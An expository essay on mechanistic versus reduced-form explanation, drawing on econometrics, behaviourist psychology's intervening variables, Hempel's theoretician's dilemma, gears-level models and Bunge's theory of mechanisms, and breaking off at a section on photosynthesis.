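# Mechanistic and Reduced-Form Explanation: What Intermediate Variables Add to Input-Output Relations

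## Input-output relations, intermediate variables and mechanisms

People can describe a system in two ways. They can give the overall relation between its inputs and outputs, as a farmer does by recording how much wheat each dose of fertiliser yields. They can also describe the steps in between: the nitrogen that the roots take up, the leaves that it helps to build, and the grain that those leaves feed. Philosophers of science call an explanation *mechanistic* when it describes such steps. Economists call the overall relation a *reduced form*, though in its strict sense the term refers to the result of solving a more detailed model for its outputs. The same distinction appears in engineering, psychology and statistics, and more recently in research on artificial neural networks.

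An *input-output relation* is a rule that gives a system's outputs from its inputs without describing what happens in between. An *intermediate variable* is a quantity that a model places between the inputs and outputs.

### A chain of two steps

Take a sealed metal case with a socket at each end. Inside sit two amplifiers, devices that multiply an incoming voltage by a fixed number. One amplifier doubles the input voltage X and sends the result, M, along a wire to its neighbour, which triples M and delivers the output voltage Y. Two equations describe the arrangement:

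M = 2X

Y = 3M

An input of 1 volt makes M equal to 2 and Y equal to 6. To get the output straight from the input, put 2X in place of M in the equation for Y:

Y = 3 × (2X) = 6X

This last equation is the reduced form for Y, and it is correct for every input that the case can handle. It omits M and the fact that the case holds two devices with a wire between them, and it contains only the product of the factors 2 and 3. A person who had only Y = 6X could not recover the missing information by algebra, since other chains give the same equation.

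To that person the case is a *black box*, a system that somebody treats only in terms of its input-output relation. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, had similar apparatus in mind, a network with input and output terminals that performs a definite operation on the present and past of the input voltage, through a structure we need not know. The past matters because the output of many real systems depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones, though the output of the two amplifiers does not. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, applies the theory of the black box to systems that an observer cannot fully inspect. His examples of systems too large and complex to treat except statistically include the brain and society. The same case is a black box to the customer who bought it but not to the engineer who built it.

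The pair of equations M = 2X and Y = 3M is a *structural model*, a set of equations each meant to describe one separate part or behaviour of the system. If somebody swaps the tripling amplifier for one that multiplies by 5, Y = 3M becomes Y = 5M and M = 2X stays the same. The reduced form changes from Y = 6X to Y = 10X, which doesn't show which part changed. Not every equation in a structural model describes a working part. In *Structural Models and Econometrics*, an essay by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the relations of economic theory include a large class that is supposed to reflect patterns of economic behaviour, definitions of new variables, and relations with a technological foundation, which is the "technological" class that the two amplifier equations fit into.

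Structural equations also have a direction that ordinary algebra lacks. Read structurally, Y = 3M means that M sets Y. A technician can rearrange the equation to M = Y/3 and calculate M from a reading of Y, but forcing the output to some other voltage does not change M.

An *intervention* shows this. Suppose the technician opens the case, cuts the wire between the amplifiers and connects a 5-volt battery to the tripling one. Then M is 5 and Y is 15, whatever X is. In the equations, M = 5 replaces M = 2X, and Y = 3M stays the same. In general, an intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the causal arrangement as it was. This differs from observation, because a technician who measures M at 5 volts in the intact case can infer that X is 2.5, whereas setting M to 5 volts gives no information about X.

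A relation is *invariant* under a stated class of interventions if it continues to hold under them. Y = 3M is invariant when the technician sets M with a battery, whereas Y = 6X holds when the technician changes only X but fails when the battery sets M. The class always has limits. Real amplifiers stop multiplying by a fixed factor once the output nears the voltage of their power supply, so even Y = 3M holds only over a range.

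The *mechanism* here is the amplifiers and wire in the case, what they do, and how the output of one amplifier feeds the other, rather than any of these equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition on which many philosophers now agree, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Mario Bunge uses the word only for the processes in a system, not for its parts. James Woodward, whose definition the encyclopedia also quotes, adds two requirements for a model of a mechanism. The generalisation that governs each component must be invariant under interventions, and it must be possible to change each generalisation independently of the others. The two amplifiers easily meet Woodward's conditions. A tissue in which every cell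 adjusts to every other might not, but it could still count as a mechanism under the minimal definition.

Philosophers use the term *phenomenal model* for a model that describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the relevant causal structure inside. Y = 6X is a phenomenal model because it leaves out that structure, and a reduced form because of its relation to a structural model. A customer who measures a few dozen voltages and draws a line of slope 6 through them has an input-output relation, but may never have thought about a structural model.

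### The textbook reduced form and the loose one

Econometrics, the branch of economics that fits models to data, has an exact definition. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, a set of lecture slides, calls a reduced form a mapping that takes exogenous variables and unobservable "structural errors" as its inputs and has endogenous variables as its outputs. Endogenous variables are those that the model determines, here M and Y. Exogenous variables, here X, come from outside it. The structural errors are influences on each step that nobody measures, and with them the chain becomes

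M = 2X + U

Y = 3M + V

where U might be electrical noise in the doubling amplifier and V noise in the tripling one. Substitution gives Y = 6X + 3U + V. What looks from outside like a single unexplained wobble in the output is a blend of two disturbances, one of them magnified threefold. Haile advises economists to name their structural errors for just this reason, because an anonymous "error term" can hide several things that behave differently.

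The full reduced form has one equation for each endogenous variable, so it includes M = 2X + U as well as the equation for Y. M no longer appears on the right-hand side, but it disappears entirely only if we keep the equation for Y and discard the other. In general, if y is the vector of endogenous variables and z the vector of predetermined variables, the structural model without errors is y = Ay + Bz, where the matrix A holds the effects of endogenous variables on one another and B holds the effects of z. Solving for y gives y = Rz with R = (I − A)⁻¹B, the form that appears in the proceedings of a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. For the two amplifiers, the only nonzero entry in A is 3, the effect of M on Y, and the only nonzero entry in B is 2, the effect of X on M. R therefore has entries 2 and 6, which gives M = 2X and Y = 6X.

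Haile's own example is a market, where the variables that drop out are not steps in a sequence. Let buyers' income be I and producers' cost be C, and suppose, with numbers chosen for convenience, that buyers demand Q = 10 + I − P at price P, while producers supply Q at the price P = Q + C. Price depends on quantity and quantity on price, so neither comes before the other. Solving the two equations together gives

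P = 5 + I/2 + C/2

Q = 5 + I/2 − C/2

Each endogenous variable now stands alone on the left side of its equation. The ½ in front of income combines the responses of buyers and producers, so it does not describe either group alone. The 6 similarly combines the effects of two amplifiers.

Theorists and econometricians use "exogenous" differently. A theorist calls a variable exogenous if the model takes it as given. An econometrician also requires the variable to be independent, in some specified sense, of the unobserved errors. Haile illustrates the difference with a monopolist. A theorist may take the quality of the monopolist's product as given and solve for price and quantity. But if the firm chose that quality knowing how strong demand would be, quality is correlated with the demand error, and an econometrician cannot use the theorist's reduced form.

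Many economists now use "reduced form" differently, to mean a study that estimates an effect without an explicit model of the behaviour behind it. CUHK's *Structural Form and Reduced Form* gives the example of comparing education levels with incomes without including how education raises income, for instance through skills. Ransom's course slides, *Introduction to Structural Models*, describe how each approach would study whether reading to children helps their cognitive development. The "reduced-form" researcher recruits families, randomly assigns them to read or not to read, later tests the children and compares the average scores. The "structural" researcher writes down a model of how children form skills, gathers data on test scores and on how parents and children spend their time, estimates the model's parameters, and then simulates what would happen if reading time were zero. Ransom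 considers both labels misnomers but uses them because everybody does.

The loose use of "reduced form" also varies. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, identifies two strands. One starts from an explicit economic model and approximates it with simple statistical techniques. The other takes the effects measured by experiments, or by substitutes for experiments, as the objects of interest. Green (2026), in *The THIRD Way in Empirical Economics Research*, contrasts "structural" work with "quasi-experimental" rather than "reduced-form" work.

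Haile thinks that most current uses of "reduced form" are wrong or incoherent. His main argument is that an "effect" is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and that nobody can define that comparison without some model, however simple. Skipping the underlying steps doesn't set a reduced-form study apart either, because every model skips some. His logic seems right, but in practice the loose label still reflects a real difference in whether the researcher has written the steps down.

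A single number can also be a reduced-form result in both senses. Suppose an experimenter takes a thousand of the metal cases and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to apply 0 volts or 1 volt. The average outputs of the two groups will differ by about 6. This is a reduced-form study in the loose sense, and its result estimates the coefficient in the textbook reduced form. Heckman recalls that the econometricians who introduced the term "structural" used it for a relation that is invariant to a class of policy interventions. By that older standard, Y = 6X is also structural, provided that X is the only thing anyone intends to change.

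### What a model is for

Whether Y = 6X is good enough depends on what somebody wants from it.

The aim of *prediction* is to know the output in advance while the system goes on working as it has. The reduced form is enough for this. The *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* gives the expected value of y for a given z as Rz. If X is going to be 4 volts, Y will be 24.

*Control* means bringing about a desired output, and a relation that predicts well may be useless for it. Ransom points out that parents who read to their children probably do other things that help them as well. The amount of reading in a home might therefore predict a child's test score quite accurately, but a programme that persuaded other parents to read might still raise scores less than expected. In the metal case, someone who wants 18 volts and can set X needs to know only that Y = 6X, and can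 set X to 3. Someone who can reach only the wire in the middle needs Y = 3M.

An *explanation* answers a "why" question. If someone asks why the output is six times the input rather than five, we can reply that one amplifier doubles the signal and the other triples it. Most people will feel that this answers the question and that "because Y = 6X" does not, though philosophers have disagreed about how much weight that feeling deserves.

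A model that contains M also helps with *discovery*, finding out what nobody yet knew about the system. An investigator can use it to look for a point inside the case where the voltage is twice the input, whereas Y = 6X doesn't specify anything to measure there. If the search fails, the investigator learns that the model was wrong about the interior.

One model may serve several of these aims, and some economists hope it will. Heckman describes the goal of structural econometrics as understanding causal mechanisms so that researchers can forecast the effects of untried interventions. *The use of structural models in econometrics* likewise gives the main benefits of a structural model as identifying mechanisms and letting researchers analyse hypothetical policies. Both statements tie explanation closely to control. A philosopher could accept what they say about forecasting and still ask whether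 explanation needs the mechanism.

For some decades the leading account of explanation gave mechanisms no special place. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and statements of the conditions that obtained, a view philosophers call the *covering-law account*. The deduction must be valid and must need the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops briefly before it rises. The drop and the rise follow from the conditions, that a glass tube partly filled with mercury was put into hot water, and from laws about how mercury and glass expand when heated and how slowly glass conducts heat. A regularity is explained in a similar way, by deducing it from a more comprehensive one, as when Galileo's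 law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws plus the mass and radius of the earth. Hempel and Oppenheim saw only a pragmatic difference between explanation and prediction, since the same deduction, made beforehand, would have predicted the event. The philosophers who revived the idea of mechanism late in the twentieth century defined their position largely against this account, pointing among other things to deductions that predict an event but do not seem to explain it.

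Suppose that Y = 6X holds for every metal case of this make, and that it counts as a law. Then the law and the fact that X is 2 entail that Y is 12, which explains the 12 volts by the covering-law standard. This explanation doesn't mention the wire or the two amplifiers. They become relevant only if someone asks why the law holds, and a customer whose predictions have never failed may see no reason to ask. If Y = 6X predicts perfectly, what does knowing about M add?

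## When an intermediate variable is shorthand and when it is a hypothesis

Whether M is shorthand or a hypothesis depends on what it stands for. Someone who has never opened the metal case can write M = 2X and Y = 3M and mean only "twice the input" by M. The two equations then restate Y = 6X. M = 3X and Y = 2M would do so equally well, and nothing found inside the case could show that one pair was right and the other wrong. But if an engineer writes M = 2X to mean that a wire in the case carries twice the input voltage, that claim could be false even if Y = 6X holds for every input.

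Psychologists met the same ambiguity in the 1930s and 1940s. The leading theorists of learning used quantities that nobody could measure directly, such as "drive" and "habit strength", to link what had happened to a rat with what it did next. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought their colleagues were conflating two kinds of variable. They proposed reserving *intervening variable* for a quantity that only summarises relations among observable things, and using *hypothetical construct* for one that refers to an unobserved entity or process. The term "intermediate variable" covers both.

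MacCorquodale and Meehl illustrate the distinction with electricity. A wire's resistance is shorthand for how many amperes will flow for a given number of volts. Statements about electrons also rest on observations, but a physicist who makes them means more than the observations that support them. They call this extra content "surplus meaning," a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

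### Tolman's and Hull's variables

Edward Tolman, who brought intervening variables into psychology, wanted them for convenience. He treated a rat's behaviour at a fork in a maze as a complicated function of conditions the experimenter controls, such as the feeding schedule and the kind of food at the goal. He used intervening variables to break this function into manageable parts. "Drive", for instance, stood for the part that depends on the feeding schedule. Tolman argued that testing every combination of conditions would be endless. MacCorquodale and Meehl found this reason weak, because an experimenter who has studied the parts separately must still test enough combinations to learn whether the parts fit together as the theory requires.

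Clark Hull's theory was more mathematical. His "habit strength" H measured how firmly training had attached a response to a stimulus. With A for its upper limit, his equation was

H = A × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of rewards the animal has received, w is the size of the reward, t is the delay before it arrives, and t′ is the mismatch in time between stimulus and response. Hull fitted the constants k, j, u and i to data. Habit strength grows with the number and size of the rewards and shrinks as either time gap lengthens.

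An experimenter can read all four variables on the right off a clock, a scale or a tally. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that one could just as well name the last bracket, say "cumulative reinforcement", or multiply some of the factors together and name the product. There are fifteen such ways to group the four factors, and all of them predict the same behaviour. If a critic asks whether cumulative reinforcement really exists, we can only check whether behaviour depends on N as the bracket requires.

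From this example they drew three marks of an intervening variable. First, its definition uses only words that an experimenter could replace with words for observable things. Second, statements about it are true if and only if the observed laws are true. Third, anyone can calculate its amount by grouping terms in those laws, without further inference. They were less sure of the third mark than of the first two, though they could not think of an exception.

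A hypothetical construct has none of these marks. Suppose that a gas consists of tiny elastic particles that obey the laws of mechanics. With a few approximations, we can deduce that its pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. We can't deduce the particle theory from this law, because the law contains nothing about particles. The particle theory could therefore be false even if experiments confirmed the law perfectly.

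The same word can serve as shorthand in one place and as a hypothesis in another. Hull's equation treats habit strength as a grouping of terms, but elsewhere he wrote of an inhibitory substance that the blood carries away, which is a claim about the animal's body. Freud's followers might introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs and later explain symptoms by saying that libido flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted unobserved things in principle, but objected that the theorist never announces the new assumptions and that nothing known about nervous tissue behaves like fluid in pipes. They thought a summary only had to be convenient, while a hypothetical construct had to have some chance of being true and be compatible with what was already known in neighbouring sciences. The variables in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve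 impulse are harder to classify, because they fitted measured curves and also suggested particles moving in the membrane.

### Skinner's shortcut and Miller's thirsty rats

B. F. Skinner kept almost entirely to summaries. His "reflex reserve", for example, was the total number of responses an animal would still make without further training. MacCorquodale and Meehl note that because he assumed nothing about inner events, no discovery about them could upset his theory.

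Skinner later argued for leaving out intermediate variables, in a passage quoted in Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). He imagined a causal chain of three links: an observable event that the experimenter controls, an inner state, and behaviour. If the first link fixes the second and the second fixes the third, then a law must connect the first directly to the third. Anyone who wants to predict or control the behaviour has to go back to the first link anyway, so Skinner proposed studying the third as a function of the first.

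The reasoning is sound for a single chain, and it uses the same substitution that turned M = 2X and Y = 3M into Y = 6X. Bunge would attack the resulting programme as black-box psychology. Neal Miller, an experimental psychologist who worked on hunger and thirst, gave a much less demanding reply than Bunge's, since it doesn't require anybody to look inside the animal.

By the 1950s most learning theorists treated thirst as an intervening variable. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, describe the agreed procedure, in which the experimenter deprives an animal of water for a stated number of hours, then measures behaviours that change with the length of the deprivation. Miller's example used several treatments and several measures. A rat can become thirsty from going without water, eating dry food, or being given a salt solution. The experimenter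 can measure how much water it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before it stops drinking.

Following Skinner's advice means connecting each of the three treatments to each of the three measures, which takes nine links. With thirst in the middle, it takes only six, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the measures. The difference grows as treatments and measures are added. Ten of each would need a hundred direct links, or twenty through thirst.

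This may look like mere bookkeeping, but the six links also commit the psychologist to something that the nine do not. A linear version makes this exact. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the amounts of the three treatments, D the level of thirst, and Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ the three measures. Then

D = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + a₃X₃

Y₁ = b₁D, Y₂ = b₂D, Y₃ = b₃D

By substitution, one more unit of treatment i changes measure j by aᵢ × bⱼ. Suppose that the a's are 1, 2 and 4 and the b's are 3, 5 and 2, in invented units. The effects are then:

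| One more unit of | Water drunk | Bar pressing | Quinine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without water | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Dry food | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Salt solution | 12 | 20 | 8 |

The second row is twice the first, and the third row is four times the first. A table has *rank one* when every row is a multiple of a single row. Filling in such a table takes five free numbers instead of nine: the three in the first row and the two multipliers. Thirst has no natural unit, so doubling every a and halving every b leaves the table unchanged. The six links therefore contain only five free numbers.

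Once experiments have supplied the first row and the first column, the theory predicts that the other four entries will be 10, 4, 20 and 8. If salt solution raised bar pressing by 14 instead of 20, and measurement error could not explain the gap, then no single variable could mediate all the effects in this linear way. Nine direct links could still fit the 14, because they can fit any table. A theorist who means nothing by "thirst" except a summary could therefore still be wrong about it, and an experimenter could show the error without examining the rat's physiology.

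The metal case gave no such opportunity. It has one input and one output, so there is only one effect to explain, the 6, and putting M in the middle does not restrict it. With m treatments and n measures there are mn effects, and a single linear intermediate variable leaves m + n − 1 of them free. It therefore restricts the effects only when there are at least two treatments and two measures.

MacCorquodale and Meehl had noticed the same kind of commitment in Hull's theory. Hull treated three measures as functions of one final variable, "reaction potential". These were how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond, and how long it keeps responding after the rewards stop. They observed that the three must then agree perfectly, apart from measurement error and momentary chance variation, though the relation between any two might be curved. This gives a test that doesn't depend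 on linear equations. If every measure rises whenever thirst rises, all the measures must rank any set of conditions in the same order.

Miller's measures of thirst sometimes disagreed, but the most striking disagreement came from his work on hunger. Rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than healthy rats when food was freely available. Yet they worked less hard to get food, and quinine put them off sooner. The damage had made them hungrier by the first measure but less hungry by the other two. No single variable that raises all three measures can produce that result, whether or not the equations are linear. One can add a second variable, such as one that governs when a meal stops, but the summary then constrains the results much less. In the linear case, two intermediate variables leave eight of the nine numbers in a three-by-three table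 free, and three variables leave all nine free.

Even when a table has rank one, we can infer little from it about the inside of the animal. If every treatment raised two quite different bodily states in the same proportion, the table would look as though all the measures depended on a single state called thirst, even though a physiologist would find two.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Miller's reply gives Skinner a reason to use fewer links. It does not show that theorists need the variable in the middle, since someone could simply list the nine effects and note that the rows are proportional. Hull himself had asked why anyone should use several equations where one would do. Hempel turned the worry into a general argument about science. He took the purpose of a theory to be the setting up of definite connections among observable phenomena, and he used "theoretical" for terms such as "electron"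 or "drive" that refer to things we cannot directly observe. The argument runs:

1. If the terms and principles of a theory serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
2. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
3. They either serve their purpose or they do not.

It follows that the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary. The argument is valid and nobody would dispute the last two premises, so it is sound if the first is true. The first premise rests on Skinner's idea that if a theory leads reliably from observed conditions to observed results, some law must link the two directly, and we could use that law instead.

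An intermediate variable is sometimes only shorthand. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, such as very dense woods and hollow iron balls. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Hempel treats specific gravity as a theoretical term for the sake of illustration, but it is just weight divided by volume, so we can replace the term with its definition and lose nothing.

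Most theoretical terms have no such definition. A scientist may know several signs of a magnetic field without having a list of observations that is equivalent to there being one. Even so, the logician William Craig proved in 1953 that such terms can in one respect be removed. If a theory's vocabulary is divided into theoretical and observational words, there is a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same consequences in those words as the first. The proof requires only that a mechanical procedure can recognise the theory's axioms, sort its vocabulary and check its proofs, and Hempel thought that practically any scientific theory could meet these conditions.

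The proof makes the result somewhat less surprising, because Craig in effect lists every observational consequence of the original theory and makes each one an axiom of the new theory. Logicians often present this by numbering all the proofs in the original theory. If proof number 50 ends in an observational sentence, the new theory gets an axiom that repeats the sentence fifty times, joined by "and". To decide whether a string of words is an axiom, a checker counts the repetitions and looks up the proof with that number. So the new theory doesn't mention electrons, but someone needs the old theory to write it down.

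Hempel's first reply is that the substitute would be almost impossible to use. It always has infinitely many axioms, even where a few observational laws would have been enough. Craig himself said that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". A defender of Skinner can accept this, because showing that the substitute is inconvenient does not show that intermediate variables are indispensable.

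Hempel also thought that theoretical terms help scientists find new laws. If "temperature" means only "the reading of a mercury thermometer", it has no meaning below mercury's freezing point. Scientists who treat the reading as one sign of temperature can add other thermometers and extend their laws to colder and hotter things. Hempel granted that scientists who had adopted the narrow definition could replace it when they needed to, without being illogical.

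His most interesting reply concerns inference that falls short of proof. He imagines a small theory about white phosphorus. In this theory, anything that is white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. White phosphorus also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. The theory lets us deduce observable signs from theoretical terms, but not the reverse. A lump could have all five signs without being white phosphorus, so we cannot deduce from the signs that it will burst into flame. The theory has no observational consequences except truths of logic, and Craig's method would turn it into a theory with no empirical content.

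A chemist could still use it. On finding a lump with all five signs, the chemist would reasonably conclude that it was probably white phosphorus and keep it away from warm air. The theoretical term lets the chemist use evidence about smell and solubility to predict fire. A follower of Skinner could add the law "anything with these five signs bursts into flame above 30°C", but someone who had never seen such a lump burn would have no reason to believe that law without first believing something about phosphorus. The dilemma's first premise therefore holds only if the whole purpose of a theory is to let us *deduce* some observations from others.

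Hempel considered another way of removing theoretical terms, devised by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Instead of naming white phosphorus, one says that there is some property such that anything with it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, and so on. The new sentence has the same observational consequences. As Hempel remarks, however, it still asserts that an unobserved property exists, so it does little to help anyone who hoped to avoid assuming such properties.

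Hempel disagrees with MacCorquodale and Meehl about what it means for drives or habit strengths to exist. In his view, to claim that they exist is to claim that the theory containing them is true, even for a term that one could define entirely through observations. He therefore saw no basis for dividing theoretical terms into those that refer to something real and those that do not. This seems right about the word "exist", but it does not remove the difference that mattered to MacCorquodale and Meehl, which is whether the observed laws alone are enough to make the theory true. Hempel also came to doubt the picture of theories his essay relied on, in which abstract axioms get their meaning from sentences that tie them to observation. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes lectures from around 1970 in which Hempel calls that picture misleading, though not strictly untenable.

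### Looking inside

Hull and Skinner argued about states that nobody in their day could inspect. In *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth asks the same question about a box that can be opened. The box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, and the winning statistical model predicts it very precisely. Two boxes could behave identically even if one had three gears inside and the other had five. The winning model would work for both, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

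Wentworth calls a model *gears-level* if it makes predictions about the inside of a system that could be false even if the model gets every output right. A model with three gears qualifies, because somebody might open the box and find five. The competition winner does not qualify. Neither does habit strength as Hull's equation defines it, since the equation includes nothing that a surgeon could look for, though his inhibitory substance does. MacCorquodale and Meehl had made nearly the same distinction when they wrote that a theory with physiological content could be false even if the observed relations held.

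Passing the test is useful even to someone who cares only about outputs, because looking inside the system provides another kind of evidence when data on behaviour are scarce. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. A table of how often each face came up summarizes the rolls. The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained the unequal frequencies using what he knew about how people make dice, and concluded that the white die was slightly shorter along the line between its 3 and its 4. Anyone who found Wolf's dice could check this with calipers, without rolling them again.

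The test also shows that Miller's argument leaves out the difference between summarizing effects and claiming how they are produced. If a psychologist uses "thirst" only to summarize nine effects, only the numbers in the table can prove the summary wrong. A psychologist who says that all three treatments act through a single group of brain cells makes a further claim, which other evidence can test. If a surgeon disabled those cells and the rat still drank more after a dose of salt, the result would count against that claim even if the table had exactly rank one.

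Wentworth holds that a model either has gears or doesn't, and that any internal structure beyond the first division only adds detail. Someone who divides a gearbox into two smaller boxes has to check that the two interact only through the shaft connecting them. They can then predict what will happen if a hammer hits one of the boxes, even if nobody has ever tried it. A model that treats the gearbox as a single lump can't be used to make such predictions, however accurate it is.

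Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that a gear in such a model is itself a black box, since the model leaves out the atoms that keep the gear rigid. Another thought that an equation describing a wheel under many conditions has more gears than a list of the right settings for one condition, though neither goes down to fundamental physics. A third argued that if any internal assumption is enough to give a model gears, nearly every model has them, and the useful question is how many. Wentworth replied that every model has a lowest level whose parts it does not explain, and that what counts is whether that level has more than one part.

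Wentworth's position is easier to defend if we apply the test to one claim at a time, because something inside the box either could refute a claim or could not. But a whole model contains many claims, and models differ in how many of their claims an inspection could refute and how precisely. The readers were therefore right that one model can have much more internal content than another. A claim can also pass the test and tell us very little, as "There is more than one part in there" does. Passing doesn't make a model true either, since a seven-gear model of a box passes as easily as a three-gear model of the same box. And a model could give the correct number of gears without describing how any of them turns the next.

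## Bunge's criteria for an explanation by mechanism

Mario Bunge wanted an explanation to describe both the parts inside a box and what they do, such as how each gear turns the next. Bunge (1919–2020) was an Argentine physicist who turned to philosophy and taught for more than forty years at McGill University in Montreal. As a realist, he took scientific theories to refer to things that exist whether or not anybody observes them. He objected to philosophers and psychologists who thought science should stop at what an observer can record, although one of his early contributions to the subject was a mathematical theory of black boxes.

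### A theory of boxes in general

*A General Black Box Theory* (Bunge, 1963) represents every kind of stimulus and response as a channel that connects a box with its surroundings. Its central postulate is that the response is a *functional* of the input, and in general a nonlinear one. A functional takes a whole curve, such as the record of an input voltage over the last minute, and gives a number, whereas an ordinary function such as Y = 6X takes one number and gives another. The theory can therefore cover boxes whose present output depends on past inputs. "Nonlinear" means that doubling the input throughout need not double the response.

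Bunge worked out the cases of a box that transmits its input perfectly, one that damps it and one that amplifies it. The metal case with two amplifiers is a simple example of the last. Memory makes things more interesting. Suppose, to invent a damping box, that a stimulus S arrives every second and that the response R is

R(t) = ½S(t) + ¼S(t − 1) + ⅛S(t − 2) + …

A single stimulus of 8 units then produces responses of 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on. A tank that loses half its water every second behaves this way, if S is the water going in and R is the water running out. So does an office whose staff answer half of the waiting letters every day.

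Bunge presented his theory as an extension of S-matrix theory, which physicists use to relate what goes into a particle collision to what comes out, without following the particles in between. He thought it could apply to any physical, biological or social system that exchanges something with its environment. He also called it superficial, because it ignores the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli and responses. Leaving out these details is also what makes the theory general, since the formula fits both the tank and the office only because it omits the water and the letters. Bunge said he built the theory to show what such an approach can and cannot do.

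In a 1964 essay on phenomenological theories, Bunge used thermodynamics and stimulus-response psychology as examples. People had praised such theories for their generality and for avoiding dubious entities such as atoms or the will. Bunge compared them to devices with dials on the outside, and defined a black-box theory as one whose variables are all *external*, that is, they describe the system as a whole. External variables need not be directly observable. Temperature is external, although we measure it only indirectly, while atomic weight is internal. Bunge's distinction therefore differs from Hempel's between observational and theoretical terms. In the metal case, M is an internal variable even though a voltmeter can measure it as easily as X.

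Three years later, in the textbook *Scientific Research*, Bunge ranked theories by depth. Black-box theories were the shallowest. Deeper theories describe the process that turns the input into the output. He first called these "representational" and later "mechanismic". He avoided "mechanistic" because it suggests mechanics, the study of forces and motion that dominated natural science in the seventeenth century. A mechanism in his sense can also be chemical, electromagnetic or economic. A campaign for or against a parliamentary bill is a political mechanism.

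### The four conditions

Bunge set out his requirements in several texts over several decades. Four of them recur or underlie the rest. The explanation must concern a concrete system, identify a process in that system, and describe the process with laws, and it must be possible to test whether the process occurs.

The condition about systems comes from *Mechanism and Explanation* (Bunge, 1997), which describes a mechanism as what makes a concrete system "tick". *Do Historians Study the Mechanisms of History?* (Plenge, 2014) quotes that article's definition of such a system as "a bundle of real things held together by some bonds or forces". Molecules, families and armies are all systems in this sense. We describe a system by listing its parts, the relations among them, and its relations with its environment. In an army, relations of command are internal, while those of combat and supply are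 external. A crowd at a football match is not a system, and neither is a social class, because no bonds unite all its members. The bourgeoisie therefore could not have a mechanism, though the firms its members own could.

The second condition follows from Bunge's 1999 definition of a mechanism as a process in a concrete system. Some processes in a system, such as the growth of an economy, are not mechanisms. A later formal definition describes the *essential mechanism* of a system over some period as the set of processes that occur only in that system and others of its kind. The essential mechanism of a postal system, for example, is to distribute mail. Bunge also allowed for nonessential mechanisms, so a process can explain something in a system without being peculiar to systems of that kind. The definition of essential mechanisms alone would exclude pumping, which occurs in both hearts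 and waterworks. He recognised mechanisms that keep a system in its present state as well as those that change it.

Bunge held in the 1997 article that to explain something properly is to exhibit a *lawful* mechanism. In his 2004 article *How Does It Work?*, he put this more bluntly as "no law, no possible mechanism". Sadovnikov (2004) quotes that line in a critical discussion, *Systemism, Social Laws, and the Limits of Social Theory*. Bunge therefore did not reject the covering-law account outright, but he thought it described only the logic of explanation. In his 2004 example, we can deduce that a wet shirt will dry in the sun from the law that wet clothes dry in sunlight, but Bunge held that this deduction brings no understanding. He wanted to add that the cloth absorbs light, which gives the water molecules more kinetic energy, until they overcome the forces that hold them to the cloth.

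The condition about testing comes more from Bunge's general account of science than from his definition of a mechanism. He included testability among the values that a field must uphold to count as scientific, and in 1999 he listed ten empirical findings next to a column of "hypothetical" mechanisms. The explanation of the drying shirt is easy to test, because if sunlight works by speeding up the water molecules, a hot iron should dry the shirt in a dark room. One of the ten social examples is much harder to test. Bunge attributes the decline of neglected social systems to falling benefits, growing internal conflict and a failure to respond to changes in the environment, and it would be difficult to find a declining organisation in which none of these had occurred.

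The 1997 article describes functional relations and rate equations as purely descriptive. Y = 6X is a functional relation, whereas a rate equation states how fast something changes. For example,

dx/dt = −kx

means that x shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. If so, half of x disappears in every period of about 0.69/k. The equation holds, at least roughly, for the charge on a capacitor that drains through a resistor, for the difference in temperature between a cup of tea and the room, and for the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample. Nobody could learn from it what carries off the charge or the heat, or why the atoms decay. Bunge compared accounts of this sort to kinematics, the part of mechanics that describes motion without mentioning forces, and thought that they explained nothing.

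The form of an equation cannot settle the matter, however. A chemist who believes that substance A turns into B, and B into C, may write

dA/dt = −k₁A

dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B

dC/dt = k₂B

These are all rate equations, but together they describe a process with an intermediate substance that another chemist could look for. Bunge could accept this, because he held that a scientific theory includes an interpretation of its symbols as well as its mathematics. The same equation could therefore be a description in one theory and part of a mechanism in another. But then we cannot dismiss an equation merely because it gives a rate, and have to ask what its author takes it to describe.

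### Photosynthesis, fertility and gravitation

The usual formula for photosynthesis is

6CO₂ + 6H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂

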